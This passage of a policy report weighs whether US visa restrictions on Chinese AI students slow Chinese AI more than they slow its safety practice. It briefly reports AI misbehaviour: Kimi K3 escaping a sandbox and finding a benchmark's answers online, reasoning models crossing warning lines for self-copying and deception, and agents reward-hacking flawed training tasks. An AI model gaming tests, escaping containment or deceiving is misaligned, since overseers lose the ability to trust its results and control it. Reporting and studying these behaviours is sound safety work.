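| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The 2025 DeepSeek data allow a rough guess at how much US experience adds to a researcher's contribution. Authors with US ties averaged about 2,170 citations, roughly three times the average of 720 that the figures for the whole group imply for the others. If a returnee contributed three times as much as a researcher without US experience, and *h* were 0.7, refusal would slow China only if more than 23% of admitted students would have returned.

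Three is probably too high an estimate of the training's effect. Strong students are more likely to go to America, so some of the gap would exist without the training, and merged profiles may widen the gap further. Citations also measure the influence of a researcher's papers, not what the researcher adds to a company's next model.

*T* is an average, though, so one exceptional person can raise it a great deal. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, was one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees. If his company would not exist without his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, those ten may well have contributed more than seven times what they would have otherwise. But Yang might have founded an AI company without the doctorate, as Liang did.

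A refused student can also get good training outside the United States. Several of DeepSeek's authors spent time in Britain, Singapore or Australia, according to Zegart and Johnston. A student who does her doctorate in Singapore and then joins a Beijing company is still well trained, which narrows the gap between *T* and *U* and makes refusal less effective.

The condition also leaves out what people who stay in America contribute to Chinese AI. They collaborate with colleagues in China and answer their questions, and a few may steal from their employers. If each of the 87 who stayed helped Chinese AI a fifth as much as an untrained researcher in China would have, the break-even value would fall from seven to a little over five.

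All of this applies to students refused at the start, as under Proclamation 10043. The proposed OPT and H-1B fees would push out graduates America has already trained, so the fees could slow Chinese AI only by deterring enough other students from coming at all.

### Why neither return rate is the true one

Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of conference authors included only people who were still in America in 2019, so it left out anyone who had already finished a doctorate there and gone home. Some of the 100 had probably settled in the country many years earlier. The sample therefore probably understates the return rate of new students. It may also be a poor guide to master's students, who make up about three-quarters of those the proclamation blocks and have had less time to build a career in America.

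The figure of ten out of 100 is uncertain even for the people it describes. The data are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, which puts the break-even value between about four and 14.

The DeepSeek sample has the opposite problem, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. It leaves out people such as a Tsinghua graduate who did a doctorate at Stanford and joined Google, however many of them there are. Most DeepSeek authors with foreign experience would therefore probably live in China even if most Chinese researchers who trained abroad stayed abroad. The 70.3% also covers people who had been to any foreign country, not only the United States.

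The most useful estimate of the return rate would come from following a group of students from the day they arrived. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* comes closest. It reports that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates up to 2018 stayed for at least five years. Its sample does not depend on where people later worked or what they published. This finding implies a return rate of at most 10% in those years, but everyone in the sample finished before the proclamation, and Chinese companies now make much better offers.

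The true rate for today's doctoral students is therefore probably somewhat above 0.10 and far below 0.70. At 0.25, which would be a large increase, a returnee would still have to contribute 2.8 times as much as she would have without American training. Under those conditions, a refusal might slightly slow Chinese AI development or slightly speed it up.

### What the United States gives up

The break-even condition includes only China's gains and losses, but many supporters of the restrictions care more about America's lead. Refusing students who would have stayed also hurts American AI, and the loss could be large. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reports that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States were from China and 37% were American.

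Suppose a researcher trained in America would contribute as much to AI in China as in the United States. By Sheehan and Zhuang's figures, admitting 100 students gives the United States 87 trained researchers and China ten. Refusing them cannot widen America's lead, however good the training is, because America would lose more than eight trained researchers for every one China lost.

At the DeepSeek rate, and assuming that everyone else stays, America gets 30 researchers and China gets 70. Admitting the students leaves China 40 trained researchers ahead, compared with 70 untrained ones if America refuses them. Once America's losses are counted, refusal helps its lead only if each trained researcher is worth at least 1.75 untrained ones, rather than just over one, so even the figure most favourable to the restrictions supports them less.

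The losses would be smaller if universities gave the empty places to equally good students who stayed just as often. Some universities could probably do this, since the best AI programmes turn away many strong applicants. But a programme that had already picked its best candidates would usually have to fill an empty place with a slightly weaker one.

### The precedent of Qian Xuesen

Critics often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who came to the United States in 1935, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. When he tried to leave, officials kept him in the country until 1955. They let him go to China around the time it released captured American airmen, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

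His story shows how much a country can lose by driving out someone it has trained. But he was a senior scientist with 20 years of American experience, including secret military work, and China then had hardly anyone who could replace him. Most people the proclamation bars are students, and China already has thousands of capable AI researchers.

His case is therefore a better argument against pushing out established researchers than against refusing new students. A supporter of the proclamation could even cite it in the proclamation's favor, since China would have lacked his American training if the United States had refused him in 1935.

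### Linwei Ding and the theft of AI secrets

A few people could matter much more than the break-even estimate suggests, because one thief can take the work of hundreds of colleagues. The best-documented recent case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked as a software engineer at Google.

Ding joined Google in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was starting his own. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of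 Google's system.

He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks. Around the same time, he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to recruit skilled people to China. He wrote in the application that he wanted to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure.

A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence about the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins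 Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

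Student visa rules would almost certainly not have stopped him. He started at Google a year before the proclamation existed, and it covers only F and J visas, which engineers in ordinary jobs at Google do not hold. If he had applied as a student under today's rules, the proclamation could have kept him out because of a link to a covered institution, but his visa interview could not have revealed what he would later do at Google. Prosecutors say he began stealing three years after he joined, when a Chinese company was courting him. The four-year limit on student visas would not have applied to him as an employee, and Google could easily have paid the H-1B fee.

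Google had a better chance of stopping him than a consular officer did, because he uploaded files to an account on the company's own cloud service for almost a year. Tighter limits on who can open such files, and alarms when someone copies thousands of pages, would also work against American thieves and hackers who don't need a visa.

Supporters can correctly reply that fewer Chinese staff would mean fewer people whom the Chinese state could recruit or threaten, but cutting their numbers would badly hurt an industry that depends so heavily on Chinese researchers. The break-even condition gives a rough idea of how common theft would have to be. If one returnee in 1,000 brought home files worth as much as the work of 1,000 researchers trained in China, the average contribution per returnee would rise by only one such researcher, from three to four, which is still well short of the seven needed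 to break even.

Known cases are a minimum, since nobody can count thefts that companies never notice. Someone might also steal a finished model, which could be worth far more than Ding's files. But anyone with the right access could do that, and most people with that access are already in the United States.

### Chips or people?

The United States also limits Chinese developers' computing power by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Training a large AI model requires thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and researchers need some of them for every experiment.

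In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. They counted cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the site's computers could use, then combined this with sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that it held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the same computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard unit of comparison. The plausible range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

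Even so, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site. Cottier and Bye think that only two other Chinese sites are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

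The shortage extends to the whole industry. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is one of the main limits. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

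Chinese developers can get around part of this shortage by using foreign computing power remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, estimates this remote capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, around 12 times the capacity of Horinger, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A change in American policy could also reduce the shortage. According to Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028.

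Skilled people can also get more out of the same chips. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model cost 42.5% less to train than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, which means it got about 1.7 times as much from each chip. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese researchers turned more towards methods that save computing power after America tightened its chip controls in 2022. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese programmers also copied open language-model projects to work on much more often, while American programmers hardly changed their behaviour. The timing does not prove that the controls caused either change, since many more people worldwide were taking up language models in those years.

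A supporter of visa restrictions could argue for limiting both chips and visas, because researchers who can save computing power are most valuable where chips are scarce. But more than half of DeepSeek's authors had never been based abroad, so American training is not essential for this work. American developers also adopt the efficiency methods that DeepSeek publishes, and can apply them to many more chips.

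The proclamation also affects few researchers. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated that about 820 students a year had come from the eleven universities to start American STEM doctorates. If a fifth of them worked on AI, that would be about 160 people. Refusing them would add about 115 home-trained researchers a year to Chinese AI, while admitting them would add 16 returnees at Sheehan and Zhuang's rate or about 115 at the DeepSeek rate. By comparison, Ma and Yang's sample from a single conference contained more than 4,000 authors working in China. Including master's students would raise the numbers, but the proclamation seems unlikely to change China's research strength by anything like the factor of 14 or 25 that separates the two countries in computing power.

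The gap between Chinese and American models also suggests how large the effect could be. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That gap reflects chip shortages, money and experience as well as any effect of the visa rules. Unless China would otherwise have been ahead, the visa rules can account for only part of those seven months, and under most of the return rates considered here, they may not have delayed China at all.

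## How do alignment methods reach Chinese developers?

Visa rules can slow the spread of safety practice only where it depends on people moving between countries. A developer in Beijing can learn some of it from published papers, regardless of US visa decisions. Other parts are hard to put in a paper.

### What a paper can carry

The technical name for training a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI published the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and a competent team with enough chips can follow it:

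1. People write good answers to thousands of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is taken to be 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.
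4. The developer adjusts the main model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1. Without the penalty, the main model tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

To make the model safer, the developer tells the people doing the ranking to put a refusal above, say, instructions for making nerve gas.

Training on written principles needs less human labour. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. A model, rather than a person, then chose which of two answers fitted the principles better. Anthropic also published the principles, so a Chinese developer can copy them or write its own.

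DeepSeek has used such methods. Its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Since more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers have never been based abroad, the company probably did not need a returnee to teach it these methods.

### What needs experience

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is harder to learn from a paper. To find out whether a new model could break into a company's computers, for example, testers build a simulated corporate network with weaknesses and divide the attack into steps. They give the model the tools a hacker would use, let it try several times, and record how far it gets.

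The British and American governments' AI testing institutes ran a test like this on Moonshot's Kimi K3, using a simulated attack with 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

Another team could copy the network, but it is harder to know whether 17 is the best K3 can do. The model might have stopped because a tool was broken or the instructions were unclear, and an experienced tester knows what to change before trying again. High scores can also mislead. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in August K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and found a benchmark's answers online, so the score alone would have overstated its ability.

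Monitoring a model in use takes similar judgement. A developer can easily buy or build software that flags suspicious conversations, but a security engineer testing her own company's network asks for much the same help as a hacker. If the software flags both, reviewers will soon have more alerts than they can check. And when a test result is worrying but unclear, someone has to persuade managers to delay a release already promised to customers.

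| Safety practice | What a developer can copy | What experienced people add |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | The method, the mathematics and often the code | Noticing that the model has learned to flatter its judges |
| Training on written principles | The method and the principles | Deciding what to do when two principles conflict |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Test questions and simulated networks | Getting the model's best performance and spotting cheating |
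| Monitoring | Software that flags conversations | Telling misuse from ordinary work |
| Release decisions | Written limits | Judging unclear results and arguing for a delay |

Chinese testers can also gain this experience without going to America. The people who now run these tests in California and London had to teach themselves, mostly within the past few years. A returnee with this experience saves a Chinese developer time and mistakes, but nobody knows how much time.

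### What Chinese researchers publish

Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation, reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia's 2026 report, which counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of research groups that Concordia considered important rose from 11 to 28.

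So the monthly output of papers roughly quadrupled while Proclamation 10043 was in force. It might have grown faster without the proclamation. AI research of every kind was also expanding, so the increase doesn't show that Chinese researchers became four times as interested in safety. But the field did not depend on a growing supply of students trained in America.

The most thorough Chinese risk reports come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers Concordia counted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) tested recent models for seven kinds of danger, including deception, self-copying and help with biological weapons. It set a yellow line for each as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models, which work through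 a problem at length before answering, crossed the yellow lines for self-copying and deception. The 2026 edition has harder hacking tests, covers five dangers and tries out ways of reducing those dangers. It examines how AI agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools.

A second set of tests comes from Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who built their own suite for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench*. Institutes like these can at least design and run dangerous-capability tests, work that seems to depend most on experience. It is not known whether their testers draw out a model's full capabilities as reliably as British or American testers do.

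### What Chinese companies do

Companies have been much slower. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. If many of the 857 were minor versions of the same model, counting every release also makes the record look worse than it is.

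Several of these companies changed their practice in autumn 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, reports that Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to check whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Z.AI, the Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model and then released the weights in stages. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it.)

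Z.AI has also helped to write rules for such releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document with Concordia. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, see how people use them, or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. They therefore recommend that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs at lower levels of capability than developers who keep their weights private should. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

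In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 by itself as moderate, about the same as an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as much better when R1 ran with a separate system that filters risky conversations. A company that downloads R1 gets the model without that filter.

Outside tests have found weak safeguards in Moonshot's models too. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. The British and American institutes later tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems.

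In October 2026, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data instead of only training the model to refuse. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, says the company also removed it from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
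| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

Moonshot could have found the basic idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which found that filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data was much harder to undo than training the model to refuse. But Moonshot could not have learned from a paper whether solving 81% of the tasks was a low enough score to release the model. The company said it did not want to publish weights that pushed the limits of what open models can do in cyberattacks, and by its own count the released model scored below DeepSeek's.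 A stricter developer might have asked how much damage a model with that score could do, and held it back.

Concordia also tests models itself. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes its platform, which tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers around the world. In May 2026 Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in the latest results, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. One would expect this if published methods spread more easily than experience, since developers can follow an established method to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but nobody has one for keeping a highly capable agent under control. The results also cover American developers, so a shortage of returnees can't be the whole explanation.

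### Who took safety practice to China?

No published study measures how much safety practice returnees have brought to Chinese developers. The only evidence comes from individual cases, and two of the clearest involve Britain.

Brian Tse, who leads Concordia and is the first contributor named on the open-weight framework, was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Concordia has since written risk frameworks with both Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.AI. This is the best example of someone with foreign AI safety experience affecting what a Chinese developer does, though Tse's background is in policy and he doesn't train models.

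Yang Yaodong earned his doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London before moving to Peking University. His group wrote *Safe RLHF* (2023), which changes the human feedback method by training separate models to score helpfulness and harm, so that an answer's usefulness can't make up for its danger. His doctorate was on reinforcement learning with several agents, not alignment, and he applied that technical skill to alignment after returning to Beijing.

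Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the case with American experience. He earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado and worked for many years at IBM's research laboratories in the United States. *AI Safety in China* reports that he chairs a new safety group at China's main standards body for AI. When Zhou left IBM in 2017, AI safety was a tiny field and IBM was not a centre of it, so he probably learned most of what he knows about AI safety in China.

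Some leading figures trained in China. Zeng Yi, senior author on *ForesightSafety Bench*, earned his doctorate at Beijing University of Technology, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, earned his at Tsinghua.

These few people are the ones who became prominent. An engineer who spent two years testing models in San Francisco and now does the same job at ByteDance would leave no public trace, but she is the sort of person who would carry the most tacit knowledge. A proper study could use researchers' career histories to find developers that had hired someone from a foreign safety team, then check whether their testing later improved more than testing at developers that had not.

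The visa rules have stopped some people from getting this training. MATS, an American programme that pairs new researchers with experienced AI safety mentors, had difficulty bringing in Chinese participants in the early 2020s because of the restrictions. But students can train in Oxford or London, where Proclamation 10043 doesn't apply. Tse's and Yang's careers suggest that British training works at least as well.

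### Other routes

University groups are the largest domestic source of safety research and make up 20 of the 28 groups in Concordia's 2026 report. Technical blogs spread practical lessons, including detailed accounts of how models cheat on particular tests, faster than journals do. A researcher in Shanghai can examine and alter an open model's internal workings without joining the company that built it.

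Conferences let people meet without emigrating. Tse and colleagues thank participants at workshops in Paris and Shanghai for their contributions, and Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, for comments on the framework. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, took part in Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcast, describes the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing that month. At the official level, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China set up a network of institutions in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American testing institutes.

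A week in Paris gives people enough time to discuss where a threshold should be, but not enough to learn how to tell whether a model has crossed it.

### Returnees from capabilities teams

Most AI company employees do not work on safety. If Ning spent her three years in California making training runs faster, she might go home knowing little more about dangerous-capability tests than an outsider who had read the company's reports. On this view, the returnees who matter most to Chinese companies bring back almost no safety practice.

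Moonshot's record seems to support this. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, has an American doctorate, yet the company's models had weak safeguards until at least mid-2026. Z.AI, whose co-founder trained at Tsinghua, released a model in stages and helped write a risk framework. An American education clearly does not guarantee good safety practice, but two companies are too few to settle the broader question, and Yang finished his doctorate in 2019, before most of the methods discussed here existed.

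But the two kinds of work overlap, so an engineer who uses human feedback to make a chatbot more popular also learns how to train it to refuse. Yang Yaodong's career shows that someone who returns with general technical skills can turn to alignment later. Even Ning, whose job was to speed up training runs, would probably have seen her company delay a release until test results were in. If she became a manager in Beijing, she would know that a leading company can delay a release for testing and survive.

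This works better for alignment methods than for the rest of safety practice. To tell whether a model is hiding its capabilities, Chinese developers would need people who had worked on a safety team or closely with one. Someone who had only seen a launch delayed would not have learned how to do it.

Few of the students kept out would have become safety specialists in China, but Chinese companies also have few safety staff. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. That would be 45 to 90 people across the nine developers that SemiAnalysis studied. The lower return rate implies that the proclamation keeps out about 16 doctoral students a year who would have worked on AI and gone home. If one in ten of them would have specialised in safety,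 China would lose one or two safety specialists a year, equal to about 2% to 4% of the 45 to 90 safety staff. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and some of these specialists would join universities instead. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety organisation in China that is seeking donations, so they have a reason to stress how few staff there are.

### Do incentives matter more than knowledge?

Chinese companies may already know how to test their models but choose not to, because testing takes time and the law doesn't require it. If so, sending them more trained people would change very little.

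A lot of evidence supports this. Publishing a test result takes no rare skill, yet the nine companies published results for fewer than one release in 25. According to an interview linked in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal duties, according to *AI Safety in China*. Another issue of *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

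Competition also discourages Chinese developers from slowing down for safety. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that Chinese project leaders want their senior researchers on capabilities and that most people think the downsides of delay are too great. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu is worried about his career, not about safety, but a manager deciding whether to delay a release could reason in the same way.

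The changes of autumn 2026 also fit this explanation. Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI all took visible steps within a few months, far too quickly for a new group of returnees to have caused them. But the pressure on the companies had changed. Officials announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system, and a government safety framework published in September added loss of control to its list of risks. About a week before Moonshot announced the cuts to K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on AI technology for creating malicious software. Moonshot must have started filtering its data before the proposal, but it may have expected the rules.

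Whether a Chinese company tests its models at all therefore probably depends mostly on its incentives, but they matter less to how well it tests them. If a regulator orders a company to check whether its model can deceive its developers, the company can comply with a weak test that finds nothing. Good testers become more useful once managers want an answer, so foreign experience may help Chinese companies more now than when few of them were interested in testing.

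CMLKevin and Sun describe a problem with the automatically marked practice tasks that developers use to train agents. A badly designed task lets the agent get full marks by cheating, which can teach it to cheat elsewhere. Two-thirds of the tasks that the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the saved history of the code. Companies have a commercial reason to fix this, since an agent that cheats is a worse product. According to CMLKevin and Sun, Chinese developers still don't assign enough people to the problem, and the students on the pair's safety courses often work for those developers.

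People with experience can also change developers' incentives. Experts helped shape recent amendments to China's rules on generative AI, according to the interview ChinAI describes, and Zhou's standards group will influence which tests companies have to run. A returnee who never works for a developer could affect every developer by helping to write a standard. But someone trained in Beijing could do that too, and Chinese officials may trust her more.

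## Do the restrictions cost more in safety than they gain in delay?

Proclamation 10043 probably deprives Chinese developers of only a few people with safety experience a year, and probably delays them little or not at all. Both effects are small because most of the students it turns away would have stayed in America. The proposed fees on OPT and H-1Bs would instead send more trained people to China, along with any safety practices they had learned. Whether that is good or bad depends on how far the harm from a Chinese AI accident could spread, and on what American companies would do with a longer lead.

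### Kept out, kept or sent home

The table compares the three things that can happen to a Chinese student like Ning.

| | Kept out | Admitted and kept | Admitted and returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese capabilities | Usually gain a researcher without American training | Gain only what she publishes or tells colleagues | Gain a researcher with American training |
| US capabilities | Lose her work | Gain her work for a whole career | Gain her work as a student and perhaps for a few years afterwards |
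| Chinese safety practice | Gains what she learns from papers, in China or in a third country | Gains only what she publishes or tells colleagues | Gains her experience, if she has any and her employer wants it |
| Rules that make it likelier | Proclamation 10043, Rubio's 2025 announcement | OPT and H-1B without the new fees | Proposed OPT and H-1B fees, the cancelled four-year limit |

The blocked $100,000 H-1B payment would mainly make returns permanent, by making it costly to hire a graduate back.

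Keeping Ning in California is the best outcome for American AI, but it also keeps her safety experience away from Chinese developers. People who want American universities to stay open and people who want Chinese developers to test their models better can therefore both oppose the proclamation but disagree about what should happen after graduation. Giving every AI doctoral graduate permanent residence would please the first group but disappoint the second, because very few graduates would take safety experience back to China.

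Returning to China isn't always the best way to spread safety methods there, though. Ning might do more for safety in China by staying in the United States, if she developed a new method at an American laboratory and her employer let her publish it. OpenAI's method for training models on human feedback spread through publication, without anyone having to return to China to teach it.

The proposed fees on Optional Practical Training (OPT) would deliberately push graduates out. Shen (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, says the government's stated aim is partly to reduce the number of people on OPT. Shen adds that the fee could apply to one student several times, for an internship before graduation, a first job and an extension. Graduates who left because they couldn't get OPT would take home little safety experience.

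### Putting numbers on safety

Suppose the United States admits 1,000 Chinese students in AI. A share *r* eventually return to China, and a share *w* of those have worked on safety or worked closely with people who did. Each of that last group has a chance *a* of persuading an employer to adopt something they learned. The expected number of adoptions is then 1,000 × *r* × *w* × *a*.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
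|---|---|---|---|
| Share who return (*r*) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Share of returnees who worked on or near safety (*w*) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Chance that an employer adopts what they bring (*a*) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Adoptions per 1,000 students | 0.25 | 37.5 | 150 |

The low value for the return share comes from data on Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers. The other values are assumptions. The low value for adoption is close to 3.6%, the share of releases for which nine Chinese developers published safety results. That share measures something different, but it shows how little some of the developers cared about safety. The high value is based on the assumption that the changes several of them made in autumn 2026 will last.

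The chance of adoption affects the result most. Starting from the low case, raising only the return share gives 0.6 adoptions, raising only the share with safety experience gives 1.5, and raising only the chance of adoption gives 2.5. Different ranges could change this order. Still, a Chinese law that made companies take testing seriously would probably do more for safety than any change in American visa rules, since it would also make employers listen to safety staff who had never left China.

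The proclamation affects perhaps 160 AI doctoral students a year, the rough figure used earlier. Admitting all of them would lead to six adoptions a year in the high case and one every 25 years in the low case. Master's students would add to this, but they spend less time in America and have less chance to learn from a safety team.

These figures overstate the loss because they ignore what refused students do at home. If 70% of them work on AI in China anyway, some will end up in safety there. CMLKevin and Sun's estimate of five to ten safety staff per company would be about 2% of a company with as many researchers as DeepSeek has named on its papers. At that rate, refusing 1,000 students would produce 14 safety workers trained at home. Admitting them would produce five returnees with safety experience in the low case and 75 in the high case. So in the low case the refusals actually give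 China more people working on safety, though with less experience. (The comparison favours the returnees, because *w* also counts people who only worked near a safety team.)

If employers listen equally to both groups, the chance of adoption affects only the size of the gain or loss. Whether there is a gain or a loss depends on the same break-even ratio as for capabilities, *h*/*r*, where *h* is the share of refused students who work on AI in China.

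American training probably multiplies a person's contribution to safety by more than it multiplies her contribution to capabilities, because China already has thousands of capable AI researchers and very few experienced safety testers. Suppose it triples her contribution to capabilities, which is probably generous, and makes her contribution to safety five times as large. With *h* at 0.7, refusing students has these effects:

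| Share of students who would have returned | Chinese capabilities | Chinese safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Refusal speeds them up | Refusal helps it |
| 14% to 23% | Refusal speeds them up | Refusal harms it |
| Above 23% | Refusal slows them down | Refusal harms it |

The United States gives up safety in exchange for delay only in the bottom row. The middle row is the worst for American interests, since China gets stronger and its developers know less about safety. The return rate for today's doctoral students is probably somewhat above 10%, so the middle row may well be the right one. If the capability multiplier is two rather than three, the middle row runs from 14% to 35%.

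The fees need a different calculation because they affect people America has already trained. Suppose they raised the share of graduates who return to China from 10% to 25%. For every 1,000 graduates, China would gain 150 trained researchers. At the high values for safety experience and adoption, it would also gain about 22 adoptions of safety practice, or one for every seven researchers. At the low values, it would gain one for every 400. Even someone who cares a great deal about Chinese safety practice should hesitate to strengthen Chinese AI companies by 400 researchers for one adoption.

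### Can safety methods spread without capabilities?

The United States wouldn't have to choose between slowing Chinese AI and spreading safety methods if those methods could reach China without also making its AI more capable. This is difficult because some methods, such as training on human feedback, make models both safer and more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite this training in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* as an example of a "capability externality", a gain in performance that comes with a gain in safety.

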